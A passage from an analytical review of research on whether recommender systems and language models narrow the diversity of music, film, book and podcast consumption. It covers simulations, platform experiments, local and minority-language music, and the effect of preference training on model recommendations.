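When users choose alone, they follow softmax, the noisy-choice formula from the discussion of preferences. Here 1/τ replaces β, and τ is how much the user explores. If one artist's value is 1 higher than another's, a user with τ = 0.25 picks the higher-valued artist 98% of the time, while a user with τ = 4 does so only 56% of the time. The team estimated each user's τ from how quickly that person had tried new items in the real data.

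The simulation covered eight recommenders and adoption rates of 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100%. After two years, individual Last.fm users had clearly more diverse listening the more they followed the recommender, and this held for all eight. On Amazon, the change was small and its direction varied.

Collective diversity mostly fell on Amazon. With a recommender called SpectralCF, the collective Gini, which rises as purchases concentrate on fewer items, went from 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. In one comparison, coffee sold 36% more at 80% adoption than at 20%, while electrical outlets sold 86% less. Users' purchases also became more alike, and with three of the recommenders the average overlap between two users more than doubled from no adoption to full adoption. On Last.fm, by contrast, the overlap grew by 15% at most and collective diversity changed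 little. A simple method that recommends items similar to those a user has already chosen did better than the others on Last.fm for both individual and collective diversity.

Some of the individual gains in measured diversity on Last.fm came from people spreading their plays more evenly over artists they already knew, rather than finding new ones. Under SpectralCF, the artists' sets of listeners barely changed from beginning to end.

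*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team, used only the Amazon data and reported a systematic trade-off in which individual diversity rose and collective diversity fell. But four months later the team had also followed the simulations month by month, and found that at any fixed adoption rate, individual diversity fell throughout the two years in both data sets. Users who relied heavily on the recommender started with higher diversity, which then declined along a similar path.

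| | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Individual diversity, higher adoption compared with lower | Small, mixed changes | Clearly higher |
| Collective diversity, higher adoption compared with lower | Mostly lower | Little change |
| Individual diversity over two years at a fixed rate | Falls | Falls |
| Collective diversity over two years at a fixed rate | Falls, then levels off | Falls mildly, then levels off |

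Barlacchi and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that the apparent gain in individual diversity is illusory. They report that diversity declines over time at all simulated adoption rates, including zero, so the simulated users evidently narrow their range even when nobody follows a recommendation. This is unsurprising, because 40% of what they consider is their own old favourites. Measuring a recommender's effect requires comparing its users with similar people who don't use it, and on Last.fm that comparison still shows a wider range with the recommender after two years. The decline is evidence only about whether people's range shrinks over time.

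The trend may also be partly an artefact of the measure. The individual Gini covers the items in a user's history, which gets longer over time. Suppose a listener with unchanging tastes plays one artist 60% of the time, another 30% and a third 10%. When this listener has played each artist once, the Gini is 0. After 100 plays, it is about 0.33. If the monthly figures are cumulative, as the definition suggests, measured diversity would decline somewhat even if tastes stayed the same.

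A simulation like this can run for two years without a company's permission and show that a mechanism is possible. But the researchers wrote the rules by which the simulated users choose, so it can't measure how large the effect is among real people. In this model, the value of an item depends on its popularity, a small bonus for rarity and random noise. Simulated users can return to a folk singer they have played before, but they can't like folk music in general. The model also leaves out boredom, cancelled subscriptions and new songs. The recommenders are standard research models, and 366 Last.fm users from almost twenty years ago are a small basis for conclusions about music streaming today.

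### Experiments on shoppers and listeners, 2013 to 2019

Fleder and Hosanagar's *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009) set out two rival views, that recommenders help people discover new products, so sales spread out, and that they reinforce whatever is already popular. The paper's models and simulations suggested that both could be true at once, with individuals buying a wider range of things while the market as a whole became more concentrated.

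Lee and Hosanagar later tested this on real shoppers. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (2017) analyses a trial from August 2013 on the Canadian website of a large retailer, with 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. Some users saw a "people who purchased this item also purchased" panel, some saw a version based on page views, and the rest saw no recommendations. Both panels used collaborative filtering, which recommends items based on patterns in what many people choose and needs no information about the items themselves.

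Sales became more concentrated under both panels. With the purchase-based panel, the best-selling product type's share of purchases rose from 2.2% to 5.6%, and the top five types' share rose from 10.0% to 14.5%. Across the whole shop, there was no clear effect on individual diversity. Among film buyers, however, individual diversity rose while collective diversity fell, as the 2009 paper had suggested. Lee and Hosanagar's explanation is that shoppers explored new types of product, but similar shoppers explored the same ones.

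Less popular products still sold more than they would have without the panels. If a niche film's sales rise from 10 to 11 while a hit's rise from 100 to 130, the niche film's share of their combined sales falls from 9.1% to 7.8%. A film-maker who needs to cover costs might be happy with the extra sale, but someone who measures diversity by market share would report a loss.

The trial is better evidence about the market than about individuals. It lasted two weeks, only 16,774 people bought anything, and most of them bought a single item, which leaves little individual diversity to measure. Films were a small part of a shop that also sold groceries and car parts, and only 993 people bought one.

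A few years later, *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) examined music listening on a much larger scale. It covered over 100 million paying users, who played songs about 70 billion times in July 2019. Unlike entropy and the Gini, its measure of diversity accounts for disparity. The measure places every song in a mathematical space, with songs that often appear in the same playlists close together, and calculates how closely a person's songs cluster around their average. Someone who plays a funk song and a Gregorian chant therefore counts as more diverse than someone who plays two Beatles songs.

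Anderson and colleagues found that, for the vast majority of Spotify users, the music they chose themselves was more diverse than the music Spotify chose for them. People whose listening became more diverse over a year also tended to shift away from Spotify's selections. The researchers note that this is an association. People may put on an automatic radio station when they are in the mood for more of the same and search by hand when they want something new, in which case the recommender did not cause the narrower listening. The researchers also counted playlists made by Spotify's editors as algorithmic listening, so part of the difference may come from letting anyone else choose, whether a person or an algorithm.

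In a week-long randomised test in the same study, 540,000 users of the free version heard playlists of music from particular decades, with one of three algorithms selecting the songs. Selecting songs close to a user's tastes instead of the most popular ones increased plays by 26% among people with narrow tastes and by 10% among people with broad tastes. The test did not measure whether the algorithms made anyone's listening more or less diverse.

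In a podcast experiment reported in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), Holtz, Carterette and colleagues randomly divided 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries, none of whom had played a podcast on the service, into two groups. For two weeks in spring 2019, both groups saw a row of ten podcasts to try. One group's row came from a model that used each person's music history. The other group saw the ten podcasts most popular among people of the same gender, age group and country.

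Personalised suggestions raised the number of podcast streams per user by 29%, entirely because more people started listening. As mentioned earlier, they also reduced the diversity of each individual's listening by 11.5%, while a measure of how much listeners differ from one another rose by 6%. Holtz and colleagues also found that the Gini coefficient of streams across the top 1,000 podcasts fell from 0.692 to 0.642, so listening as a whole became less concentrated.

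The first figure covers only people who played at least one podcast. Across all users, average individual entropy rose by 21%, because people who play nothing have an entropy of 0 and the personalised row led many of them to start listening. The fall in diversity among listeners is the better guide to whether personalisation narrows people's range. The estimated fall for users who would have listened under either condition was similar, at 11.3%.

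The effects shrank quickly once the test was over. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that people return to their old habits when the suggestions stop. But Spotify gave the personalised row to all users from late May, so the two groups then saw the same kind of suggestions and would probably have become more alike anyway. Two weeks is also very little time to form a habit.

### Newer evidence from Netflix

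Recommenders have improved a great deal since these experiments. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, the Netflix study mentioned earlier, tested a more recent system on 8,559,252 subscribers. For 60 days from February to April 2025, Netflix stopped updating the recommender for some of them and kept updating it for others. The updates moved viewing away from the biggest hits and towards moderately popular titles, but made little difference to the most obscure ones.

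The paper explains this with a model in which the recommender tries to identify the title a viewer would like best, and recommends a hit when it can't. In the invented figures below, the older version recognises 50% of the viewers who would prefer a moderately popular title and 10% of those who would prefer a niche one. The newer version recognises 70% and 20%, respectively.

| Out of 100 viewers | Hit | Moderately popular title | Niche title |
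|---|---|---|---|
| Would like this best | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Get this recommendation from the older version | 84 | 15 | 1 |
| Get this recommendation from the newer version | 77 | 21 | 2 |

Both versions have popularity bias, but the newer one has less. Most of the benefit goes to the middle group, because those titles have enough viewers for the system to learn from and enough potential fans for the learning to matter. Niche titles get twice as many recommendations in this example, but still far fewer than one for each of the ten viewers who would like them best.

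A second Netflix paper, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, compares several recommendation systems using a statistical model fitted to the viewing of two million American users. According to the model, going back to matrix factorisation, the method Netflix used about ten years earlier, would cut engagement by 4% and make viewing less diverse. Recommending the most popular titles to everyone would cut engagement by 12% and also make viewing less diverse. Random recommendations would cut engagement by 16% and barely increase diversity.

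The last result suggests that removing the recommendation algorithm may not increase diversity. People who get random suggestions can still ignore most of them and search for the series everybody at work is talking about.

These papers weaken the case for treating the 2013 retail trial as typical. Its collaborative filters followed a 2001 design, and the limits of that generation of software may account for part of the concentration it found. However, everyone who worked on the 2025 experiment was employed by Netflix at the time. More importantly, Netflix had roughly 7,000 titles in the United States, while music services carry vastly more tracks, many of which hardly anyone plays. A better algorithm can get more out of limited data, but it has very little data on a song that nobody has played.

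### How producers respond

The studies discussed so far treat the available works as fixed, but over several years musicians and record labels can change what they make. *Playing to the Algorithm* (Schnidman, 2026) estimates this response with an economic model in which listeners decide whether to play a song, Spotify's recommender selects which songs to show them, and rights holders, such as labels, release a song if they expect it to earn more than it costs. The listener data come from 160 million Spotify sessions in 2018.

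In Schnidman's data, listeners are more likely to play longer songs, but the recommendation system is more likely to suggest shorter ones. A label that wants streams needs both plays and recommendations, so it releases shorter songs than it would if only listeners' preferences mattered. Schnidman also estimates that songs on Billboard's Hot 100, the main American chart, have become about 40 seconds shorter since 2010 in connection with streaming and recommenders. This is a correlation, and other changes in the music business may explain some of the decline.

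Schnidman then uses the model to estimate what would happen if Spotify recommended songs in either of two other ways. Both leave listeners worse off, but the estimates have changed considerably since Schnidman's doctoral thesis on the same question, *Music Ex Machina* (2025).

| Compared with Spotify's actual recommender | 2025 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of consumer welfare with random recommendations | 4% | 2% |
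| Loss of consumer welfare with purely popularity-based recommendations | 13% | 5% |
| Extra length of songs with random recommendations | 33 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Cost of releasing a song that enters Spotify's Top 200 | $170,000 | $1.9 million |

The first three results still point in the same direction, but they have shrunk by at least half, and the estimated cost of a hit has grown about elevenfold. Basing a policy on the exact numbers would be unwise.

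Schnidman concludes that recommenders have reduced the variety of music while increasing both the number of songs released and consumer welfare. These findings are compatible because more songs can come out while songs become more alike in length, tempo and danceability, which Stirling would call a fall in disparity. The additional songs give more choice to listeners who like the prevailing style, but not to those who like eight-minute songs.

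"Consumer welfare" here means the benefit inferred from what people choose to play, so it has the usual problems of revealed preferences, including that those choices partly reflect tastes the services helped to form. The characteristics in the model also capture little about the music. Two songs of the same length and tempo can come from different traditions, so the model could miss a large cultural loss or show a loss of variety when no cultural variety was lost.

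### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because studies compare recommendations with different things. Lee and Hosanagar compared them with no recommendations, Holtz and colleagues compared them with a list of popular podcasts, and Netflix compared its recommender with a slightly older version of itself. As an invented example, suppose the ten most popular works in a market would get the following shares of all plays.

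| What users see | Share of plays going to the top ten works |
|---|---|
| No recommendations | 30% |
| A simple recommender | 40% |
| A better recommender | 37% |
| The same list of popular works for everyone | 50% |

Within the same market, a recommender's effect on diversity depends on what it replaces. Consumption would become more concentrated if a company introduced the simple recommender where there had been nothing, but more diverse if the company used it to replace the list of popular works, or upgraded from it to the better recommender. Nobody has compared all four conditions in one experiment, but the order fits the published results reasonably well. In the Netflix model, too, the current system leads to more diverse viewing than either the older method or the popularity list.

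Whether a recommender is good or bad for diversity depends on what would replace it. Without personalisation, a streaming service may well show everyone the same chart or home page, which would probably concentrate listening further. But the same recommender might be much worse for diversity than a world in which people find music through many separate shops, stations and friends, and that comparison cannot be tested by an experiment inside a single platform.

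The choice of measure also matters, but it explains less than one might expect. Holtz and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from Lee and Hosanagar's partly because they counted podcast categories, whereas earlier work measured how sales were spread over products. But their Gini coefficient over individual podcasts also fell, so the findings on collective diversity still conflict when the measures are similar. The different baselines and the data behind the recommendations seem to explain the conflict better. The podcast model used each person's own music history, while the shop's panels relied heavily on what other customers had bought, so one customer's purchases could affect what others were shown.

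Individual and collective diversity can therefore move in the same direction or in opposite ones. Among the Canadian film buyers, individuals' choices became more varied while the market became more concentrated. The reverse happened among the podcast listeners. In the Last.fm simulation, one recommender did well on both kinds of diversity, while a shared urn lowers both. Collective diversity depends on whether the recommender sends different people to different works, which is partly a design decision.

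Long-term effects are the hardest to establish. The retail trial and the podcast experiment each lasted two weeks, and the Netflix experiment lasted 60 days. Anderson and colleagues followed users for a year and found that people with broad tastes one July mostly still had them the next. However, they ranked each person against others who listened a similar amount, so the ranks would have stayed the same if everyone's range had shrunk equally.

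Claims about how recommenders affect people over many years therefore rest mainly on simulations and theoretical models, including Knight's, and these differ even on whether people get bored. The field experiments give better evidence, but over a shorter period. They suggest that modern personalisation spreads consumption more widely than popularity lists do, mostly benefiting moderately popular works, and that it can narrow what individuals choose. Even in a less concentrated market, nearly all the works could still come from the same few countries.

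## Whether recommenders displace local and minority-language works

American music makes up a large share of the data that recommenders learn from. *Oh, Behave! Country Representation Dynamics Created by Feedback Loops* (Lesota, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) used a sample of 2.3 million listening records from Last.fm. Only 13% of the users were American, but 45% of the records were for tracks by American artists, so most of the listening to American music came from people in other countries. Finnish tracks made up 2% of the records.

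This advantage could grow by itself. Suppose an American song and a Finnish song would each please 60% of the people who hear them. A cautious service starts every new song with an estimate of 30%, weighted as if three of ten listeners had liked it. After 1,000 people have heard the American song and 600 have liked it, its estimate is (3 + 600)/(10 + 1,000), or about 60%. Only ten people have heard the Finnish song and six of them liked it, so its estimate is (3 + 6)/(10 + 10), or 45%. The service therefore recommends the American song and gathers no more data on the Finnish one.

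Some algorithms work against this advantage. ItemKNN, a fairly old method, recommends songs similar to those a user has already played, and treats two songs as similar if the same people play both. In its simplest form, the similarity of songs A and B is

similarity = (listeners who play both) / √(listeners of A × listeners of B)

Suppose 20 people play a Finnish folk song. Ten of them also play a second folk song, which has 20 listeners in all, and 15 of the first song's listeners play an American hit with 2,000 listeners. The second folk song scores 10/√(20 × 20) = 0.5, while the hit scores 15/√(20 × 2,000) = 0.075. The second folk song scores higher, although fewer of the 20 people play it, because the formula divides by popularity.

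### A measure of local bias

Matrosova, Louail and colleagues (2024), in *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?*, define a recommender's local bias by comparing what it recommends with what people play. For a user u, let L(u) be the share of the user's streams that are of music from the user's own country, and R(u) the share of recommended tracks that are. With M users,

local bias = (1/M) Σᵤ (R(u) − L(u))

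A positive result means that the recommender suggests more local music than people listen to, and a negative one means that it suggests less.

If the listener in Finland played 200 tracks last month and 60 were Finnish, L is 0.3. If two of the ten songs on the home page are Finnish, R is 0.2, and this listener contributes −0.1. If three were Finnish, the contribution would be zero.

A second listener plays 10% Finnish music and also gets two Finnish songs out of ten. This listener contributes +0.1, so the average is zero, even though the service gives one listener too little Finnish music and the other too much.

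The formula also uses people's existing listening as the baseline. If a service has already reduced someone's Finnish listening from 50% to 30%, and now recommends 30% Finnish music, its local bias is zero. A recommender can therefore displace a lot of local music without this showing up in the measure.

### Conflicting results from the same algorithms

*Traces of Globalization in Online Music Consumption Patterns* (Lesota, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues, 2022) compared recommendations with listening in 20 countries, using Last.fm data on about 13,000 people. It tested two recommenders, ItemKNN and NeuMF. NeuMF is a neural network that learns a numerical profile for each user and each track and predicts which tracks will suit which users. It recommended a larger share of American music than people had listened to. For example, American music made up about 40% of German users' listening but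 about 50% of the tracks NeuMF recommended to them. ItemKNN tended to favour domestic music in many of the countries.

Of the 20 countries in this study, Finland was the least influenced by American music, and its users listened to a lot of Finnish music.

In the 2024 simulation, Lesota and colleagues examined what might happen over time with five personalised algorithms and a simple list of the most popular tracks. In each of 100 rounds, the recommender offered every simulated user ten tracks they hadn't played, the user accepted one, and the recommender trained again on the enlarged data. The table gives some of the results as relative changes, so −35% means that a local share of 30% would fall to 19.5%.

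| Change in the local share of users' listening histories | Finland | Japan | Italy | UK | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of the most popular tracks | −53% | −67% | −58% | −4% | −23% |
| NeuMF | −35% | −67% | −57% | −6% | −20% |
| ItemKNN | +16% | +19% | +50% | −15% | +2% |
| LightGCN, which uses the network of links between users and tracks | −1% | +10% | +49% | −10% | −4% |

Lesota and colleagues give Finland as an example of the less represented countries whose users are most affected. Their figures don't really support this choice. Under NeuMF, Finnish music lost about a third of its share, but Japanese and Italian music lost more than half. Under ItemKNN, Finnish music gained, although the gain was not statistically significant. Finland also had the median number of tracks among the 15 countries that the paper analyses separately.

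The NeuMF results fit the suspected mechanism fairly well. Across the 15 countries, losses tend to be larger for those with fewer tracks in the data, ranging from 3% for the United States to 67% for Japan. But ItemKNN learned from the same data and mostly avoided such losses, so scarce data doesn't have to lead to fewer slots. The list of popular tracks was as bad as NeuMF or worse for Finland, Japan and Italy, which is another reason to compare a recommender with what would replace it before blaming it.

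With most algorithms, the share of local music fell in more countries than the share of American music rose. Lesota and colleagues infer that tracks from other foreign countries were also gradually replacing local ones. Averages can hide changes for individual users. ItemKNN barely changed the average local share, but it moved individual users further from their original mix of local, American and other music than any other personalised algorithm did.

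These simulated users never replay a song and never find one without the recommender. A real Finnish listener who returns to the same Finnish album every week would hear a larger share of local music than in the simulation. Some national samples are also small, with only 101 users in Japan.

Matrosova and colleagues first repeated the 2022 set-up on Last.fm data and got similar results. They then used it to test ItemKNN and NeuMF on March 2019 data from 30,000 users of the streaming service Deezer, split equally between France, Germany and Brazil. Both algorithms showed a positive local bias in all three countries.

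One likely reason is that Last.fm attracts music enthusiasts, who are not typical listeners. Only one of the ten tracks its French users played most was by a French artist, and it was in English. On Deezer, seven of the top ten were by French artists. The share of local music among Brazilian users was 2.5 times as high on Deezer as on Last.fm.

The direction of the bias also depended on technical choices that the 2022 study had not varied:

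- **Training data.** When the team trained the models on one country's Last.fm users at a time, NeuMF's bias in Germany became positive and ItemKNN's bias in Brazil became negative.
- **List length.** In one case, NeuMF's bias was negative for lists of 10 to 45 tracks and positive for lists of 50 to 100.
- **Chance.** The team trained each model 20 times. For French Last.fm users, NeuMF sometimes favoured local music and sometimes disfavoured it, depending on the training run.

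Even the amount of local music that people play is uncertain, because it depends on how artists are assigned to countries. French artists had 50% of French users' labelled streams when artists were assigned to the country where they are mainly active, but 34% when they were assigned to their country of origin. Switching definitions was enough to reverse NeuMF's apparent bias in Germany. Labels from MusicBrainz, the open encyclopedia used for labels in the Last.fm studies, gave a French share of 38%. Some of its labels look doubtful, since Matrosova and colleagues' list of popular tracks labels the Norwegian band a-ha as Dutch.

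For Brazilian users, country of activity was known for only 41% of streams, and 48% of those were Brazilian. If none of the remaining streams were Brazilian, the true local share would be about 19%, and if all of them were, it would be about 78%. The target could be anywhere in that range, so it is hard to say whether a recommender gives Brazilians too little Brazilian music.

We therefore cannot conclude from the 2022 study that recommenders in general favour American music, or from the Deezer data that they favour local music. Brazil had the highest positive bias in nearly all the Deezer tests, but most other patterns depended on the set-up. None of these studies directly measures displacement, which would require comparing what people play with and without a particular recommender. Matrosova and colleagues cite earlier work in which only a minority of users relied mainly on algorithmic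 recommendations to choose their music, which limits how much even a strongly biased recommender could change listening.

### Local artists in the charts

Charts record what people play, however they found it, and in much of Europe they show local music doing well. In *'Glocalisation' of Music Streaming within and across Europe*, Page and Dalla Riva (2023) found domestic artists rising in national top tens. They use "glocalisation" to mean that stronger local music has accompanied global platforms. Will Page was formerly Spotify's chief economist. According to Spotify, French artists held 70% of the places in its daily top 50 for France in 2024. Martua (2026), in *All the streams. Where are the crowds?*, reports that local music now also dominates streaming charts across Southeast Asia.

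IMPALA, which represents independent music companies, objects in *New EU discoverability study underlines value of diversity* (2026) that top charts give a very incomplete picture. It has an interest in saying so, because those companies' artists often sell outside the charts, but the Deezer data suggest that it is right. French artists had seven of the ten most-played tracks among French users but, using the same labels, only 38% of all labelled streams.

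A rise in local music's share of the charts also doesn't show that recommenders helped. The share may have risen because the mix of people using streaming changed. Suppose the first 100 subscribers in a country are enthusiasts who play 20% local music, and 300 ordinary listeners who play 40% join later. If everyone plays the same amount, the local share rises from 20% to 35% without anyone changing their habits. The share might even have risen more without the recommender.

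A place in the charts also does not guarantee a living. Martua describes AntiNRML, an Indonesian collective whose artists have hundreds of millions of Spotify plays for songs that mix hip-hop with the local genre dangdut. In April 2026 they performed in Jakarta at a venue for about 2,000 people.

In Australia, by contrast, studies have found local artists losing ground. The Point's *Spotify Wrapped is a stitch-up for Australian artists* (2026) states that most people's lists of their most-played songs of the year won't include any Australian artists, as in the previous year. This describes how little Australian music people play, but doesn't establish why.

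The University of Melbourne's *Is Spotify's AI 'killing' Australian music?* analyses more than two million tracks and gives more direct evidence about recommendations. Spotify's algorithmic playlists were less likely than its editors' playlists to include diverse or regionally specific music. They drew on only a quarter as many different tracks, and in every country studied they were very similar in composition to the American ones. The researchers conclude that the algorithms reproduce American tastes as global norms.

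The similarity between countries' playlists is better evidence for this than the small number of tracks, because a playlist could draw on very few tracks that were all Australian. If the algorithms closely followed Australian listening, the Australian playlists would probably differ noticeably from the American ones, unless Australians and Americans already liked much the same music. They may to some extent, in which case the playlists would reflect a preference as well as reinforce it.

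### Does a distinct language protect local music?

One difference between Australia and France is language. Songs in French come from a limited number of countries, while an Australian who wants songs in English can choose from the whole American catalogue. Language could also affect collaborative filters. If people who play one Finnish-language song mostly play others, those songs form a cluster that an algorithm can easily find. Australian songs share their listeners with songs from everywhere else, so they are less likely to form a distinct cluster.

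The 2022 Last.fm study gives this idea some support. Users in Australia and Canada had the highest shares of listening to American artists, at about 50%, and below-average shares of listening to artists from their own countries. However, British users gave about 30% of their listening to British artists, the highest domestic share outside the United States. A large, long-established music industry can apparently keep a domestic audience without the protection of a separate language.

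A separate language doesn't always bring a high domestic share, either. Italian, Dutch and Ukrainian users also played more American music and less domestic music than average. Polish, Turkish and Russian users played less of both than average and more music from other countries. But Last.fm users seem to play less local music than the general public, so these results are weaker evidence against the explanation than they appear.

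Language alone can't explain why domestic artists have risen in European charts, because Finns, for example, spoke Finnish before streaming too. Something else must have changed, such as recording becoming cheaper or streaming reaching more of the population, though a distinct language may determine which countries benefit.

Musicians in small countries that share a language with a large neighbour could face more competition. Someone in Austria who listens to German-language rap shares their taste with many more people in Germany than in Austria, so a recommender that bases its suggestions on listeners with similar tastes may suggest mostly rappers from Germany. Switzerland has this problem in several languages. Schweizer Musikzeitung's *European study on the discoverability of cultural content in the digital world*, which reproduces a press release from the Swiss Music Council, adds that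 platforms treat English-language songs from Switzerland as part of the global English repertoire. Swiss musicians who sing in English to reach a larger audience therefore compete with millions of other releases.

A distinct language seems to help local music at home, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for success there. It can also make it harder for songs to reach foreign listeners, on whom musicians in small countries may depend. According to Spotify, more than 80% of the royalties in its Belgian figures came from listeners outside the country. If every recommender strongly favoured local music, Belgian musicians might gain some listeners in Belgium and lose many more abroad.

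### The European Commission's study

The study by Clarke and colleagues is the broadest so far of how visible European works are online. A consortium of six organisations worked on it from April 2024 to April 2026, combining interviews, focus groups and a survey with analyses of charts, playlists, recommendations and catalogue data. It concentrates on music and books and leaves out film and television, where EU law already sets quotas.

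In the streaming charts, 38% of songs were European, with 24% by domestic artists and 14% by artists from other EU countries. ECSA's *Discoverability of Diverse European Cultural Content in the Digital Environment* (2026), a set of slides that the study team presented to composers, classes the other 62% as "Non-EU / other", which would include British and Norwegian songs as well as American ones. The domestic share is much lower than Spotify's 70% for France, so France is a poor guide to Europe as a whole.

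The study's most relevant part is an experiment with the official recommendation tool of a popular music streaming service. Side-Line's *Is Europe's music being erased on streaming platforms like Spotify?* describes the results in the 339-page final report. The researchers gave the tool lists of artists or songs and measured how much local music it recommended in return:

- When the list included no local artists, the share of local songs in the recommendations was close to 0% in every country.
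- When the researchers added local songs to the list, the local share of the recommendations rose, but by different amounts in different countries.
- In some smaller countries that share a language with a larger market, the local share of the recommendations stayed well below that of the list.

Music Equality, a Bulgarian group that campaigns for musicians in southeast Europe, sees this as proof that Spotify discriminates. Pedder, in *New EU report finds that Spotify's algorithm is "erasing" artists*, quotes the group as saying that the system dilutes local culture "Every time. For every country." That claim goes further than the results Side-Line describes, which show a clear shortfall only in some smaller countries. Six of the eleven countries the group is concerned with are also outside the EU, and the reported differences are between member states. Side-Line's editor, who reviewed the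 final report, adds that it doesn't say Spotify alone caused every outcome.

Clarke and colleagues draw the milder conclusion that recommenders can pick up an existing taste for national music. Both interpretations have some basis. A recommender would probably work reasonably well for a listener in Finland who plays plenty of Finnish metal. But a teenager who has only ever played American pop would get almost no Finnish music from it, and so have little chance to develop a taste for it.

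Whether the second result is a fault depends on the aim. Under the preference target, a service has no obvious reason to recommend Finnish songs to someone who has shown no interest in them. But if it never plays any, it can't find out whether the listener would like them. This is Knight's self-confirming equilibrium, applied to a country's music instead of a style. Playing a few Finnish songs would be an easy way to find out, and the listener's own interests could justify it.

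The experiment tested only how one tool responds to a short list of songs, which contains much less information than years of listening. Services can also use a person's location, age and searches, so a long-standing subscriber's home page may look quite different.

People as well as algorithms choose what listeners see. Of the users surveyed for the study, 85% use playlists, and the top position on a leading playlist can bring a song about 14 million extra streams. Side-Line reports that the study cites a finding by Arcom, the French media regulator, of a "pronounced linguistic bias towards English in curated playlists". According to Pedder, Spotify has no editors who focus on southeast Europe, a region of more than 55 million people. The Melbourne researchers found that editors' playlists in Australia were more varied than algorithmic ones, so a region without its own editors may lack the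 part of the service most likely to help it.

Some of the disadvantage comes from errors in the data that recommenders use. Side-Line cites estimates that 5–10% of catalogue metadata, the information attached to each track, has problems, and that these affect music in non-Latin scripts more. If an artist's name is spelled three ways in Latin letters, an algorithm may treat that artist as three obscure ones. Fixing the metadata would help Bulgarian and Greek musicians without requiring anyone to listen to music they like less.

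For books, Clarke and colleagues found that EU titles usually made up less than 10% of the most popular books on platforms aimed at a global audience. National titles did much better on local platforms and on the national storefronts of international ones. This is partly to be expected, since worldwide bestseller lists mostly reflect large markets and many European books have no English translation. The low share shows that EU titles have low visibility on global platforms, but not how much recommendation algorithms contribute to it.

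Readers still appear to be interested in local writers. In the study's survey, 70% said they were very likely to read authors from their own country. About three quarters of book sales in Europe take place in physical shops, so a global platform's recommendations currently influence reading less than streaming services influence music listening.

### What country figures leave out

Most of this evidence is about countries, and a country's music may be in any language. Matrosova and colleagues report the ten tracks that French Deezer users played most. Seven are by French artists, but two of those seven are in English. Six of the ten are in French, including one by the Belgian singer Angèle. The list is therefore 70% local by country and 60% local by language, and only five tracks are local by both measures.

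For a minority language, the difference can be much larger. Suppose the ten-song home page of a Sámi speaker in Finland used to have two songs in Finnish and one in Northern Sámi, all by artists from Finland, and now has four in Finnish and none in Sámi. The local share has risen from 30% to 40%, and every measure based on nationality would count this as an improvement. To detect the loss, researchers would need to label songs by language, recalculate the bias, and have enough Sámi speakers in the data. The Last.fm study's country analysis left out countries with fewer than 100 users, and few samples would include 100 Sámi speakers.

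Surveys give only a rough indication. Side-Line reports that 27% of respondents in the Commission's study agreed that streaming services help them discover music in other languages, while 42% disagreed. These answers don't distinguish minority languages from widely spoken ones, since "other languages" could mean English, Spanish or Sámi to a Finnish speaker.

*Recommender Systems and Democracy* (Osipov, 2026), a doctoral thesis at Trinity College Dublin, is about linguistic diversity in a different sense. Osipov used sock-puppet accounts, which are fake users controlled by a researcher, to record what YouTube and the Russian content platform Dzen recommended in English and Russian, then analysed the range of language and sentiment in the recommendations. Osipov concludes that recommenders narrow linguistic diversity by amplifying dominant ways of talking about a subject, which leaves people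 with fewer ways to interpret it.

This thesis is qualitative, so it can't show how large the narrowing is. It studies variety within two very widely spoken languages, so it isn't evidence that recommenders push out small languages. It does suggest that counting languages could miss a loss of variety within each one. A Finnish listener might get ten songs in Finnish that all resemble the same American hit, and a user might get ten videos in Russian that all take the same view.

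Languages other than English can also displace smaller ones. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), a community-informed audit of how platforms prioritise colonial content, draws on research about language policy in Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan and the Soviet Union. A Kyrgyz singer may have to compete with songs in Russian as well as English. Most of the music studies track only American and local shares, so they would count the Russian songs as "other".

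## What language models recommend when asked for a film, book or song

A recommender learns little about a song that few people play. A language model relies instead on what people have written. If the listener in Finland asks a chatbot for a good film without mentioning their tastes, the model names titles that are likely to follow such a request, given the reviews, lists, encyclopedia articles and forum threads it learned from.

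The tone of those texts matters as well as their quantity. If thousands of people mention a blockbuster only to complain about it, its title appears often in them but with few recommendations.

Works that little has been written about are at a disadvantage. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models recall entities and events prominent in the Global North with high accuracy, but omit or invent comparable ones from elsewhere. In one benchmark, models ranked American holidays accurately but did much worse on cultural events in Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. That benchmark covered events rather than books or films, but models could easily omit or invent works in the same way when asked for a novel in Northern Sámi.

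### How preference training sharpens the answer

Training on text produces a base model, which gives every possible answer a probability. Developers then usually train it further on comparisons, in which people (or a model standing in for them) see several answers to a request and pick the best. Developers use these choices to estimate a reward, a number that is higher for answers that tend to be picked.

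The further training looks for the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The usual penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. With this penalty, the best solution has a simple form, which is a standard result:

P_tuned(y) ∝ P_base(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here y is an answer, r(y) is its reward, and ∝ means that we rescale the results to add up to 1. A small β makes it cheap to move away from the base model, so the reward dominates. (This β has a different job from the one in the earlier formula for noisy choices.)

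Suppose the base model recommends film A to our Finnish viewer 60% of the time and film B 40%. Film A's reward is 1 higher than film B's, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies A's weight, relative to B's, by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39. The weights become 0.6 × 7.39 = 4.43 and 0.4, so the model now recommends A about 92% of the time and B about 8%.

| | Film A | Film B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 40% |
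| A's reward is 1 higher, β = 1 | 80% | 20% |
| A's reward is 1 higher, β = 0.5 | 92% | 8% |
| A's reward is 1 higher, β = 0.25 | 99% | 1% |
| B's reward is 1 higher, β = 0.5 | 17% | 83% |

Under the method that developers most often use to turn comparisons into rewards, a reward gap of 1 means that film A wins about 73% of comparisons. The other 27% favour film B, but the tuned model recommends it only 8% of the time. If a million people ask the same question, tuning cuts film B's recommendations from 400,000 to about 83,000.

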